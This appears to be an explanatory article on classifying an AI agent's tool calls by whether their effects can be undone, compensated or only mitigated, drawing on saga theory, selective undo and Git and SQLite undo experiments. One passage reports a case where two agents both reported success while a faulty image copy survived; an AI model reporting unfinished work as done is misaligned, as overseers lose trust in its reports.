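# Classifying software agent actions as reversible, compensable or irreversible

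## What is being classified: an agent's tool calls and their effects

A software agent is a language model that acts by calling tools in a loop. It can edit files, query databases, book travel and send messages, often with no human involvement between steps. Stopping the agent does not undo the changes it has already made. Engineers and researchers therefore sort an agent's actions by whether someone could later restore the earlier state exactly, compensate for the change with a further step, only reduce the harm, or do nothing useful. These distinctions draw heavily on 1980s database research on long-running transactions, known as sagas.

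### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

An agent's model chooses the steps itself, whereas in an ordinary chatbot the person drives each exchange. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an Anthropic policy post from April 2026, describes a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. In the post's example, an agent handles receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, chooses a category, and submits the expense through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge, the agent may pause and ask whether to look up the expense policy before trying again. Most of these steps only read or compute, but submitting the expense puts a record into a system that other people use.

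The model produces only output such as text, and other software, usually called the harness, turns that output into action. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define the harness as all the code that executes between model calls, which parses tool calls, runs them, formats the results and assembles the next prompt. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that the term has no single definition. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, distinguishes the harness from the environment, meaning the files, browsers, databases and programming interfaces on which the agent works. This distinction is useful for recovery because a harness can log every call it passes on but can reverse a call only as far as the environment allows.

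The unit being classified is a tool call, a single request to run a named tool with given arguments. Classifying whole tools is often too coarse, since the same database tool may run a harmless query or a mass deletion. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, classify a call on the assumption that it succeeds as requested, which sets aside tools that malfunction. They also classify it relative to a principal, the person or account whose existing authority is available for recovery. If an agent working under an ordinary employee's account deletes a shared folder that only an administrator can restore, the folder is recoverable in some sense, but not by that principal.

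### Context and world state

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into two layers. Epistemic state is the agent's context, beliefs and accumulated information, which in practice means the running text of instructions, reasoning and tool results. World state is what the agent's calls have changed outside that context. The context is data that the harness stores, so the harness can always truncate it to an earlier point. World state can be rolled back only in part, and how far depends on which calls produced it. The paper leaves tokens used and time elapsed out of both layers because neither can be recovered.

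The loop is simple enough to write down. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, use c for the context, s for the state of the environment, u for the model's decision and o for the observation that comes back. At each step t:

- uₜ ~ π(cₜ): the model π draws a decision from its context.
- (sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) = T(sₜ, uₜ): the decision moves the environment to a new state and returns an observation.
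- cₜ₊₁ = U(cₜ, uₜ, oₜ₊₁): the decision and the observation join the context.

The model has no direct access to the external state s, only to the observations that have reached its context c. Halting the agent prevents further tool calls u but leaves s as the last call left it. Cutting c back to an earlier point changes what the model will do next but also leaves s unchanged. This can make matters worse, because the agent then works from a context with no record of the booking it made or the email it sent.

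AgentRewind, a better recovery system, saves both layers together. It records a checkpoint (cₜ, sₜ) each time the model makes a decision, and a rewind restores the context and the files to the same moment. However, sₜ covers only the workspace directory tree. Zhuang and colleagues state that the system cannot undo network requests, calls to external services or other effects outside the workspace.

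Commercial tools have similar limits. According to its documentation, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets the user rewind the conversation, the code, or both, options that correspond to the two layers. Rewinding the code reverses edits that the agent made with its file-editing tools, but it does not cover files changed by shell commands, nor most edits by subagents (further copies of the model to which the agent delegates part of the job). The rewind may therefore reverse one call but not another, even if both leave identical bytes on the disk.

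The same limit applies to software without language models, and researchers studying crash recovery in distributed systems met it long ago. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues observe in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* that a printer cannot take back a printed character and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has dispensed. The standard precaution is to hold back any output until the system can guarantee that it will recover the state that produced that output. This keeps a restarted program consistent with what it has already printed or paid out. It helps less when an agent's output was a mistake in the first place, because recovering the state that produced a wrong email does not help the person who received it.

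Restoring a checkpoint can also add new effects. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, describes how a restore can duplicate a payment. The model regenerates the payment request in slightly different words, the outside service treats it as new, and the payment goes through a second time. AgentRewind avoids this for steps before the checkpoint by reading their results from a log instead of running them again. But the outside effects of steps after the checkpoint remain, and the agent may repeat them.

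An agent's context can always be cut back, but this means clearing every copy that harnesses and model servers keep. Besides the prompt, these include the session transcript, any long-term memory the agent has written, and the key-value cache, where the server stores intermediate computations on text it has already processed. Shah and Kathrotia report an audit across seven families of open-weight models in which leftover cache from an abandoned branch changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request did not contain the discarded text. Rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. The operator owns all these copies and can clear them, unlike a customer's memory of an email.

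Zhai and colleagues conclude from the two layers that an agent's flexibility is bounded by the reversibility of its calls. Suppose the user changes the request halfway through and an earlier call now conflicts with it. If the call changed nothing, there is nothing to undo. If it has an exact inverse, the agent has to run the inverse. If it has only a compensating action, some penalty is unavoidable, and if it has neither, no plan can fully satisfy the new request. A better planner does not change this, but better tools might, such as a booking interface with a cancellation function. The proof follows directly from the definitions of the classes, so it is sound but doesn't help with the practical difficulty, which is deciding which class each call belongs in.

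Their experiments do show what happens when an agent's instructions change but the effects of its earlier actions remain. In one run, the user changed an event from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after the agent had already sent out a proposal. A policy that added the new instruction and continued left the old proposal in place, and a model acting as judge scored the result 1 out of 5. A policy that compensated for the proposal and then replanned scored 3. The average scores over 144 runs per policy were much closer, at 2.78 and 3.07 respectively. The tools were simulated.

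### How much work exists on rollback

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with persistent state, mostly from 2023 to mid-2026, by the operations each one addresses. Of these, 269 address retrieving stored state and 200 address writing it. Only 27 expose a rollback mechanism, and none reports how often recovery from corruption succeeds or what resources it takes.

The figure of 27 is an estimate. A second coder labelled a sample of 236 works blind, and the two coders agreed on the rollback label for only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked. But the survey team aimed many of its searches at rollback, deletion and related subjects, so poorly targeted searches are unlikely to explain the scarcity. Even if the true figure were three times as high, the contrast with retrieval would remain. However, the corpus is research literature, so the count doesn't directly measure how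 many deployed tools have an undo function.

The total also combines three kinds of rollback that work very differently. Rollback of internal state reverts a stored fact or a summary in the agent's own memory. Rollback of a workflow compensates for a multi-step task that the agent left half done. Rollback of an external effect undoes something already committed in the world, such as a payment or a deletion. Ding and colleagues give no separate counts, but they judge that external rollback is rarer than one would assume from the total. External rollback also matters most for the calls considered below, since a mechanism that repairs only the agent's memory cannot reverse a payment.

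### Four remedies and five example calls

The remedies for an effect, from the most complete to the least, are these:

- An effect is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state exactly, within a stated list of what counts as part of that state (the effect boundary).
- It is compensable if exact restoration is impossible but a known further action, at a bounded cost, reaches a state accepted as equivalent.
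- It allows partial mitigation if a further action reduces the harm but leaves a difference that nobody has agreed to accept.
- It is irreversible if no available action restores the earlier state, compensates for the change or materially reduces the effect.

Five tool calls serve as running examples. The last column gives the classification most people would reach first, though several of these change with the circumstances.

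| Call | What it changes outside the context | Remedy at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a calendar | Nothing | None needed |
| Editing a private file | The contents of one file | Exact undo, given a saved copy and the right to write it back |
| Booking a ticket with a cancellation fee | A reservation and a payment | Compensation: cancel and pay the fee |
| Emailing a customer | What the customer has received and may have read | Partial mitigation: send a correction |
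| Deleting the only copy of a database | The data | None |

Calls that only read data, such as reading a calendar, are easy to classify, and some schemes give them their own class. Zhai and colleagues label theirs "idempotent", which is slightly inaccurate. An idempotent operation has the same effect whether it runs once or twice, so it can still change something, as setting a flag to "on" does.

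Sources disagree about how to classify the email. Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable, with a correction as the compensating action. Waghmare and Sufi put the intended delivery of content to outsiders in the least recoverable of their five classes, even where the sender can later delete the stored message. Under the definitions above, the classification depends on whether the people affected accept the result of the correction. The email was compensable if the customer and the company both regard a wrong delivery date followed by a prompt correction as no worse than a right date. If the email disclosed another customer's account details, a correction would not compensate for it, because nobody has agreed to accept the disclosure.

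### Severity, permission and the chance of error

A tool call's class describes what options would remain if the decision to make the call turned out to be a mistake. This is separate from whether the call is permitted. Anthropic's apps let users set each action to always allow, ask first or block, so an agent may, for example, read a calendar freely but need approval before it sends an invitation. These settings record what the user will tolerate. An account may have permission to delete a database that has no backup, even though the deletion can't be reversed. The class also doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to be wrong. If the owner asked for the deletion and the agent carried it out correctly, the deletion is still irreversible.

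How much harm an action does is separate from whether it can be reversed. An email thanking a customer for an order cannot be recalled, but it harms no one. A reversible change can do grave damage before it is reversed, as a routine firewall upgrade did at the Australian telecoms company Optus shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025. People made that change, not an AI agent. iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage* reports that the upgrade caused calls to Triple Zero, the national emergency number, to fail for 13 hours before the company apparently rolled it back. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* puts the outage at 14 hours and reports that about 75 per cent of more than 600 emergency calls through the affected part of the network failed. *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall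 upgrade* (Manekar and Lahiri, 2025) attributes two deaths to the outage.

Whether the upgrade was reversible depends on the effect boundary. It was reversible if the boundary included only the firewall's configuration, but not if it also included the callers, since no rollback could connect the calls that had failed. Either way, the class leaves out how much harm each hour would do and how soon anyone would notice, both of which an operator needed to know. Optus's chief executive said that the network's telemetry had shown nothing abnormal after the change, and that the company did not specifically monitor the carriage of emergency calls.

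## Exact undo: what it takes to restore an earlier state

To undo a call exactly is to return the world state to what it was before the call. Zhai and colleagues define this through an inverse action. Write exec(a) for the change that action a makes to the world state. The action is reversible if there is another action a⁻¹ such that

exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id

The symbol ∘ means that the change on the right happens first, and id is the change that leaves everything as it was. Running a and then a⁻¹ must therefore have the same effect as doing nothing. In the paper's two examples, deleting a file reverses creating it, and unsetting a flag reverses setting it.

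### Inverses and the effect boundary

In both examples, the undo works only from some starting states. If an agent sets a flag that was already on, the call changes nothing, but unsetting the flag afterwards turns it off instead of restoring the earlier state. Setting a flag leaves it on whether it was on or off before, so no single action can restore the earlier state in both cases. Creating a file has the same problem if the tool silently replaces an existing file of that name, because deleting the new file doesn't bring back the old one.

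An inverse therefore usually applies only to one call made in one state, and building it requires information from that state. In *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*, Prakash and Knister describe a text-editor operation, DelChar(10), which deletes the character at position 10. Its inverse has to reinsert that character, so the editor stores the operation in its history as DelChar(10, c), where c is the deleted character.

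The sign ≡ also needs interpreting, because no undo restores everything. Creating and then deleting a file may leave the folder with a new modification time and the system log with two new entries. Whether the undo counts as exact depends on whether the effect boundary includes these changes. Waghmare and Sufi specify the boundaries used in their experiments on Git, a program that keeps versions of files, and SQLite, a small database engine. The Git boundary covers the latest commit on the branch, the staging area (the file versions lined up for the next commit), the working files and the markers of an unfinished merge. It leaves out Git's log of past branch positions, stored objects that no branch refers to, and timestamps. The SQLite boundary covers tables and rows but not the layout of bytes in the database file.

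A narrow enough boundary makes almost any call reversible. If the boundary contained only the sender's mail folder, deleting the stored copy would exactly undo sending an email. A claim of exact undo is therefore informative only if the boundary includes what the affected people care about.

### Recording, authority and outside observers

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration:

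- **Recording:** a version history, or a copy saved before the call, holds the prior state in full.
- **Authority:** the principal can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
- **No outside observers:** no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Each of these conditions can fail while the other two hold. Recording failed in one of the Git tests. A user stages one version of a file and then keeps editing it. The agent clears the staging area with a reset, and the undo adds the file again. This stages the working version instead of the one the user had staged. The principal had all the permissions it needed and no outsider was involved, but the undo had no copy of the staged version to restore.

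The loss is greater when a call destroys the only copy of something. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for running several agents on shared state, notes that nothing can reconstruct a dropped database once the command has run. Each tool in the system therefore has three parts. A "prepare" step runs immediately before the change and saves whatever is needed to undo it, which for a dropped database is a dump of its structure and rows. An "exec" step makes the change, and a "reverse" script can restore the earlier state. The saved material lasts only until the agent's session commits its work, after which the change can no longer be undone this way. *L3M* (2026) describes another agent harness with a simpler method for files, which stores a file's old bytes before a file tool writes to it.

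The information needed to restore an earlier state may exist even though the principal lacks the authority to use it. Suppose an agent working under a document owner's account transfers ownership to a colleague. The audit log names the former owner and no outsider has noticed the change, but only the colleague can now transfer the document back. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) makes this requirement for authority central to its definition of a reversible change, which is one where the software running the agent can restore the object from a recent snapshot "without external coordination". By that definition, deleting a file from a remote store outside that software's control is irreversible, even if the store's operator has a backup. Waghmare and Sufi use a separate class, "hard to recover", for recovery that depends on another person or an outside process. This separate class is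 more useful to a person deciding whether to approve a call, since asking an operator for a backup is slow but often works.

Outside observation is the hardest of the three to check. An agent might make a private code repository public and switch it back ten minutes later. The old setting is on record and the same account can restore it, but someone may have copied the code in between. *L3M* puts such cases in its "agent-reversible" tier, where the harness can restore the agent's own state but others may already have seen the effect.

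Read literally, this requirement would exclude many ordinary edits. Changing a shared document may send an automatic notice to everyone who follows it, possibly including outsiders. To avoid this problem, Waghmare and Sufi ignore incidental notices and classify the call by whether someone can recover the document. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every notification would assign a higher class. Their convention is practical, but a call in their "restorable" class may still have disclosed information to someone.

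### Restoring a file after someone else has edited it

The three requirements describe the moment just after the call. In practice an undo often comes later, when other people may have changed the same object. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files. They compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit:

- A whole-file snapshot writes back the saved copy regardless of what has happened since.
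- An unchanged-only guard writes back the saved copy only if the file is still exactly as the agent left it.
- A three-way merge compares the text before the agent's edit, the text after it and the current text, and tries to remove only the agent's part.

Each policy was run in four situations, with four versions of the file that differed in character set and line endings, for a total of 48 observations. For each policy and situation, all four versions gave the same result.

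| Situation | Whole-file snapshot | Unchanged-only guard | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Later edit to another paragraph | Later edit erased | Undo deferred, later edit kept | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Later edit to the same line | Later edit erased | Undo deferred, later edit kept | Undo deferred, later edit kept |
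| No saved copy available | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld |

The snapshot restored the original bytes every time it ran, so it always passed the test in the formal definition. It also erased the later writer's work in all eight observations that included such work. Deferring protects that work but leaves the agent's mistake in place until a person deals with it. Only the merge removed the mistake and kept the later edit, and only when the two were in different paragraphs.

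The count of 48 overstates the evidence because character sets and line endings have little to do with whether one edit overwrites another. The experiment amounts to about a dozen distinct cases, and most of their outcomes were predictable from how each policy works. It is best read as a demonstration that restoring the starting state and undoing a mistake are different goals.

### Git and SQLite

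The same researchers then tested six existing tools, three for Git and three for SQLite. They ran the tools unmodified through local servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. They tested 16 scenarios with two text samples each, for 32 observations, and a full repeat gave identical results. Undo worked in the simplest cases. A soft reset, which moves the branch back without changing the files, exactly reversed an ordinary commit, and dropping a newly created plain table returned the database to its earlier state.

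The soft reset failed when the commit completed a merge:

1. A user starts merging another branch into the current one. Git combines the files and pauses before committing. It writes three markers, MERGE_HEAD, MERGE_MSG and MERGE_MODE, which record that a merge is under way and which commit is coming in.
2. The agent calls the commit tool. Git creates the merge commit and removes the markers, since the merge is now complete.
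3. The harness runs the documented undo, a soft reset to the previous commit. According to Git's documentation, this moves the branch and leaves the staging area and working files unchanged.
4. The branch, the staging area and the files now match their earlier state, but the markers do not come back.

A user who looked only at the files would think the undo had worked, but if they commit again, Git will record an ordinary commit rather than a merge, and the history will not show that the other branch's work was included. Waghmare and Sufi had labelled the commit tool "restorable" before running the test, and they concluded that the label needs a condition. Another procedure might still work, such as having the harness save the three marker files before the commit and put them back afterwards.

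In SQLite, the leftover was an internal table called sqlite_sequence. A database designer can mark a column AUTOINCREMENT so that each new row gets an ID higher than any the table has held before. According to SQLite's documentation, the engine tracks the highest ID in sqlite_sequence, which it creates automatically when the first such table is added to a database. If the agent adds that first table and then drops it, sqlite_sequence remains, empty. The undo is not exact, because sqlite_sequence lies within the stated boundary. Few people would mind the difference, and if the user accepts it, the drop is a compensating action.

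Dropping a table can also do damage. Suppose the agent creates a plain table by mistake, a colleague adds a row to it, and the harness then undoes the agent's call by dropping the table. This restores the database to exactly the state it was in before the agent acted, but it also deletes the colleague's row.

A third SQLite tool, which changes existing rows, commits its change before it returns a result. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* lists database transactions with rollback as reversible, but the ROLLBACK command can undo only a transaction that is still open, so it was too late to use by the time the agent could notice an error. A conditional reverse update did work. It uses saved values to restore the old value only where the row still holds the agent's value.

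Six of the 16 scenarios included a later writer:

| Agent's call | Later change | What the harness did | Starting state restored? | Later work kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | Another commit | Soft reset by one commit | No | No |
| Commit | Another commit | Guard deferred the undo | No | Yes |
| Create table | New row in it | Dropped the table | Yes | No |
| Create table | New row in it | Guard deferred the undo | No | Yes |
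| Update a row | Change to another row | Conditional reverse update | No | Yes |
| Update a row | Change to the same row | Conditional reverse update, which matched no rows | No | Yes |

The soft reset in the first row went wrong because the undo command used a relative name, HEAD~1, which means the commit before the latest one. A colleague had committed after the agent, so the reset removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's mistake in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk. An undo that names the agent's commit explicitly would avoid this particular error.

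The last two columns show why the starting state is a poor standard once someone else has changed the data. The only undo that restored it also erased a colleague's row. The best outcome came when the agent's update was followed by a colleague's change to another row. The harness reversed the update and kept the colleague's change, but a comparison with the starting state would count this as a failure. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that an undo should be tested on whether it preserves later legitimate changes, as well as on whether it removes the mistaken effect.

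These experiments used only local, synthetic files and databases, and the researchers chose the scenarios to probe specific claims, so the results do not indicate how often undo fails in deployed systems. The tests were also designed so that no outsider could see anything, and they did not cover changes in permissions. They therefore provide evidence about recording and later writers, but hardly any about authority or outside observation.

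The later writers also always finished before the undo began. In a live system, someone might save a file after a guard checks it but before the harness restores it, and the guard would then fail to protect their work. The conditional SQL update is less exposed to this because the database checks and writes in a single statement, but the study did not test that either.

### Selective undo in shared editors

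In the early 1990s, researchers building group editing software faced the problem of undoing one person's change after others had made later ones. The usual undo command works backward from the most recent change. Berlage notes in *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects* that it therefore cannot remove an earlier command without also removing everything after it. In a shared document, that means removing other people's work.

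Prakash and Knister proposed instead that undoing operation A should leave the document in the state it would have reached if every operation except A had happened. If s is the starting state, a the agent's change and b a later writer's change, the undo should produce b(s). Restoring a snapshot gives s, which loses b. Running the inverse of a gives a⁻¹(b(a(s))), which equals b(s) if the two changes commute, meaning that b(a(s)) = a(b(s)). Edits to different rows of a table commute, but creating a table and adding a row to it do not, because the row can't exist without the table.

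Undoing an edit may require adjusting its position even when the later edits are independent of it. In one of their examples, the text is "abcd". One user inserts x at position 4, giving "abcxd", and another inserts y at position 1, giving "yabcxd". The plain inverse of the first insertion would delete the character at position 4, which is now c, so the correct undo deletes the character at position 5. Their algorithm finds this position by moving the unwanted operation to the end of the history, swapping it with each later operation and correcting positions along the way. The editor can then run the operation's inverse. If the algorithm reaches a later operation that it can't swap, such as one that changed the same characters, there is a conflict and the undo fails unless the user undoes the later operation too.

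Ignoring conflicts produces odd results. Prakash and Knister describe a circle of radius 6. One operation doubles the radius to 12, and a second sets it to 4. If a user undoes the doubling by halving the current radius, the circle ends up with radius 2, which it never had before. If the user then undoes the second operation by restoring the radius to 12, the radius is twice the original. Undoing the two operations in the opposite order restores the original radius of 6.

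Systems differ on what to do instead. Under the rule above, the editor refuses to undo the doubling because both operations concern the same circle. The data-versioning system in *Baseline* (2025) lets a later write to the same place override the undo, so the radius would stay at 4, as it would have without the doubling. Both rules protect the later writer's change. For an agent's harness, refusing has the advantage that a person learns the two changes conflicted.

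*A Constraint-based Approach for Generating Transformation Patterns* (2015) lists three properties that research on shared editors requires of an inverse operation. First, an operation followed by its inverse must have no effect. Second, a do-undo pair must not alter anyone else's operation. Third, the operation that performs the undo must be the same whichever of two simultaneous edits is applied first. The paper attributes all known undo puzzles in such editors to violations of the second and third properties.

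### When later work depends on the mistake

A later writer may also have relied on a mistaken value without changing it. In Prakash and Knister's example, one user changes the abstract of a paper, and another reads the new abstract and then edits a different section. They leave the application's designer to judge whether the second edit depends on the first.

Databases can trace such dependence more mechanically. The standard remedy for a bad transaction is to restore a backup and replay the log up to the moment before the error, which removes every later transaction, good or bad. This becomes less acceptable the longer an error goes unnoticed, because more good work has accumulated (Jajodia, Ammann and Liu, *Trusted Recovery from Information Attacks*, 2001). Lomet, Vagena and Barga built a database that also logs what each transaction reads (*Recovery from "Bad" User Transactions*, 2006).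 It invalidates the data that the bad transaction wrote, then the data written by any transaction that read it, and so on down the chain. In their worked example, five transactions follow the bad one. The database withdraws the results of the three that depend on it, directly or through another transaction, and keeps the results of the other two. Restoring a backup would have removed all five.

Commercial databases offer a more limited version. Oracle's database can back out a committed transaction while it stays online. It looks for later transactions that changed the same row, reused a deleted row's key or changed a value linked to one that the bad transaction had changed. TechTarget's *How to perform Oracle Flashback Transaction Queries* names the four options for handling them:

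- CASCADE backs out the dependent transactions as well.
- NOCASCADE, the default, stops with an error if there are any.
- NOCASCADE_FORCE ignores them and proceeds.
- NONCONFLICT_ONLY reverses only the rows that do not conflict, which may leave the original transaction half undone.

Oracle's list of dependencies omits any transaction that only read a wrong value and used it to compute something elsewhere. The procedure also cannot back out changes to table structure, so it would not help if an agent had created or altered a table. A person makes the final decision by explicitly committing the result.

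Agents read widely before they act, which makes dependence through reading more likely. Lyu and colleagues recorded a case on a live cluster where a faulty update had left several services running a bad software image. One agent listed the affected services and repaired them. Meanwhile, a second agent had read the bad image from one service and used it to set up a trial copy. The repair missed the copy, which did not exist when the first agent made its list, and both agents reported success. Restoring every object that the faulty update had changed would also have missed the copy.

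Their system fixes an order among the agents at the start. If a write arrives out of order, the system undoes the writes that belong after it, applies the late one and then reapplies the others. If something an agent has read later changes, the system notifies the agent, and the agent's model decides which of its own actions need repair. On ten workloads where agents competed for the same state, uncoordinated agents passed 13 per cent of trials, while agents under this system came within 5 per cent of the correctness of running one at a time. The method assumes that every write goes through a registered tool, so it does not protect a person who edits the same cluster by hand. It also needs an inverse for each write it may have to undo. Outgoing email and payments have none, so the system holds those calls until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

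## Compensation: making good what cannot be taken back

An agent that has paid a supplier or booked a flight usually cannot undo the action, but it can often compensate by requesting a refund or cancelling the reservation. Database researchers developed much of the theory of compensation in the 1980s and early 1990s.

### Real actions and compensating transactions

A database transaction is a group of actions that must either all take effect or leave no trace. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, sorted the actions inside transactions into three categories:

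- **Unprotected** actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing.
- **Protected** actions, such as ordinary database updates, are ones the system can undo, and must undo if the transaction fails.
- **Real** actions are ones that nobody can undo. Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and aeroplane wings.

In a later interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, Gray added drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile.

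Gray's system defers real actions, much as crash-recovery systems hold back output. It logs them and performs them only after the transaction commits. Each action has an identifier, such as a sequence number, so a crash partway through the list does not cause a cash machine to dispense the same cash twice.

When a committed transaction turns out to be wrong, the remedy is another transaction. For example, an employer that has underpaid someone pays the difference. Gray points out that bookkeepers worked this way long before computers. They never altered the books, but annotated the error and added a compensating entry, so the books kept a full history.

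Gray's main example is a human travel agent who arranges flights, a car and a hotel for a customer who may later cancel. The customer thinks of the trip as one transaction, but each airline or hotel treats its own booking as complete once made. The travel agent cannot abort a completed booking and has to ask the company to cancel it. Gray proposed that each booking return the name and parameters of the transaction that would cancel it, and that the system keep these in a log the user can read. Where no automatic compensation existed, the log entry could send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

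### How compensation differs from undo

Unlike restoring a file, cancelling a flight leaves traces, such as the airline's record of the booking and the charge and partial refund on the traveller's card statement. It also usually costs money. According to Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site for software designers, providers who hold something for a customer are at a disadvantage if the customer then cancels, so they typically sell more than they have and may also charge for the cancellation, as airlines do.

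Most compensations have a time limit. A hotel may refund a booking until noon on the day before arrival and keep the money after that, so the booking call stops being compensable at noon even if no one does anything. A stop-payment order on a cheque works only until the bank pays.

Finally, someone must accept the result. A program can check a restored file against the original, but only the traveller can decide whether a refund minus a €100 fee is enough. Agreeing on terms in advance helps. An airline's fare rules fix the fee and the deadline before the purchase, so a harness could read them and classify the booking as compensable with some confidence, but most emails have no such rules.

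### The saga procedure

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, turned compensation into a general procedure. They were concerned with transactions that last for hours or days. A database normally locks the records that a transaction uses until it ends, so a long transaction keeps everyone else waiting. They proposed splitting it into a series of short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which commits and releases its locks immediately. Each step Tᵢ has a compensating transaction Cᵢ. They called the whole series a saga, and the system guarantees that it ends in one of two ways:

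- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ
- T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁, for some j smaller than n

The procedure is as follows:

1. The program announces the start of the saga, and the system logs it.
2. The program runs T₁. When T₁ ends, the system logs which compensation belongs to it and any parameters that C₁ will need, such as a booking number.
3. The program continues in the same way with T₂ and the later steps. If Tₙ commits, the saga is complete.
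4. If the program gives up partway through a step, the database rolls back that unfinished step in the ordinary way, from saved old values.
5. The system then reads the log and runs the compensations for the completed steps, starting with the latest.
6. If the machine crashes during any of this, the log shows which compensations are still to run.

A compensation generally can't restore an old value. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations and the saga adds one, making 41. Two other customers then book, making 43. If the saga fails, its compensation must subtract one, leaving 42. Writing back 40 would erase the other customers' reservations from the count, just as restoring a whole-file snapshot erased later writers' edits in the tests described above.

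Running compensations in reverse order is the safe default because later steps may rely on earlier ones, but it isn't always necessary. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a design guide for cloud software, allows other orders and lets some compensations run in parallel.

Sagas also need more preparation than ordinary undo. A database can roll back an unfinished transaction using only the old values in its log, but it needs a working program to compensate for a finished one. Garcia-Molina and Salem therefore have the system reliably store the code for each compensation by the time its step commits. The equivalent for an agent is to find out how to cancel a booking before making it.

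A saga can also recover by going forward. If the system saves the program's state between steps, it can return to the last save-point after a crash and continue from there. For example, if it saved the state after T₂ and crashed during T₄, it rolls back T₄, runs C₃, and then runs T₃ and T₄ again. If it saves the state before every step, and every step eventually succeeds when retried, it needs no compensations. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest this for jobs such as computing interest on every account in a bank.

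### The order of the steps

Many tasks include both steps that can be compensated and steps that can only go forward. Database researchers in the early 1990s named three kinds of step, and their terms are still in use. A *compensatable* step has a compensation. A *retriable* step will eventually succeed if the system keeps trying. A *pivot* is neither, so it may fail for good, and once it succeeds, the system cannot compensate for it.

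The safe order is compensatable steps first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. If anything fails before the pivot commits, the system can compensate for everything done so far. After the pivot commits, only steps that are sure to succeed remain, so the saga can finish. A saga with two pivots has no such guarantee, because the second might fail after the first has committed.

The order of an agent's actions can matter a lot. For example, an agent might have to book a hotel, a flight and a concert ticket for a trip that is worthwhile only if it gets all three.

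| Step | Chance that it fails | Cost of backing out |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 20% | €20 fee |
| Flight | 10% | €100 fee |
| Concert ticket | 10% | €300, the full price |

The concert ticket is the pivot, since the seller gives no refunds. A fourth step, sending the traveller the itinerary, is retriable and comes last. If the failures are independent, the agent completes the trip 64.8 per cent of the time whatever order it uses, but the expected loss from failed attempts varies:

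| Order | Expected loss per attempt |
|---|---|
| Concert, flight, hotel | €91.80 |
| Flight, hotel, concert | €26.64 |
| Hotel, flight, concert | €10.24 |

In the last row, the hotel succeeds and the flight then fails in 8 per cent of attempts, with a loss of €20 each time. In another 7.2 per cent, the hotel and flight both succeed but the concert ticket fails, with a loss of €120. The expected loss per attempt is 0.08 × 20 + 0.072 × 120 = €10.24.

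The cheapest order follows from comparing neighbouring steps. Let step i succeed with probability sᵢ and cost cᵢ to back out of. If i comes just before k, the order matters only when one of them fails. With i first, the agent pays cᵢ if i succeeds and k fails, which has probability sᵢ(1 − sₖ). With k first, it pays cₖ with probability sₖ(1 − sᵢ). Putting i first is therefore cheaper when

cᵢsᵢ / (1 − sᵢ) < cₖsₖ / (1 − sₖ)

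The agent should run the steps in increasing order of this quantity, which is 80 for the hotel, 900 for the flight and 2,700 for the concert ticket. Steps that often fail and are cheap to cancel come first. A retriable step has a close to zero chance of permanent failure, so its quantity is very large and it goes last.

The compensatable–pivot–retriable order does not always minimise the expected loss. If the flight failed only 2 per cent of the time, its value would rise to 4,900, and buying the concert ticket first would cut the expected loss from €9.73 to €6.21, but would sometimes leave the traveller with a ticket to a concert they can't reach. The standard order guarantees that a failed saga ends with everything compensated, which here costs €3.52 per attempt. Giving up that guarantee is reasonable when the pivot is a concert ticket, but not when it is the deletion of a customer's only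 records.

The calculation assumes that the agent can book in any order. Often it can't, because the hotel dates depend on which flight is available. The calculation also assumes that someone knows the failure rates, which are rarely published.

### Correctness when others have already acted

Since a saga releases its locks after every step, other people can see and use its intermediate results. If the saga later fails, the database could also withdraw any work that relied on those results, as the systems for tracing bad transactions do, but compensation is meant to avoid this. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) presents a model that covers several types of correct compensation, from traditional undo to compensations written for a single application.

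One demanding standard compares the outcome with a history in which the unwanted transaction never ran. Let T be that transaction, D the programs of other users who acted after it, C the compensation and s the starting state. The compensation is perfect if

C(D(T(s))) = D(s)

Here D(s) is what the same programs would have done if T had never happened. This is the standard Prakash and Knister used for selective undo, extended to programs that make decisions.

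The reservation count above meets this standard. The two later customers would have booked anyway, and the count ends at 42 with or without the failed saga. Suppose instead that the saga takes the last seat on the plane. Another customer's program finds the flight full and books with a different airline. The saga then fails and its compensation frees the seat, but without the saga the other customer would have been in it. No compensation by the first airline can meet the standard in this case, even though this one corrected the seat count.

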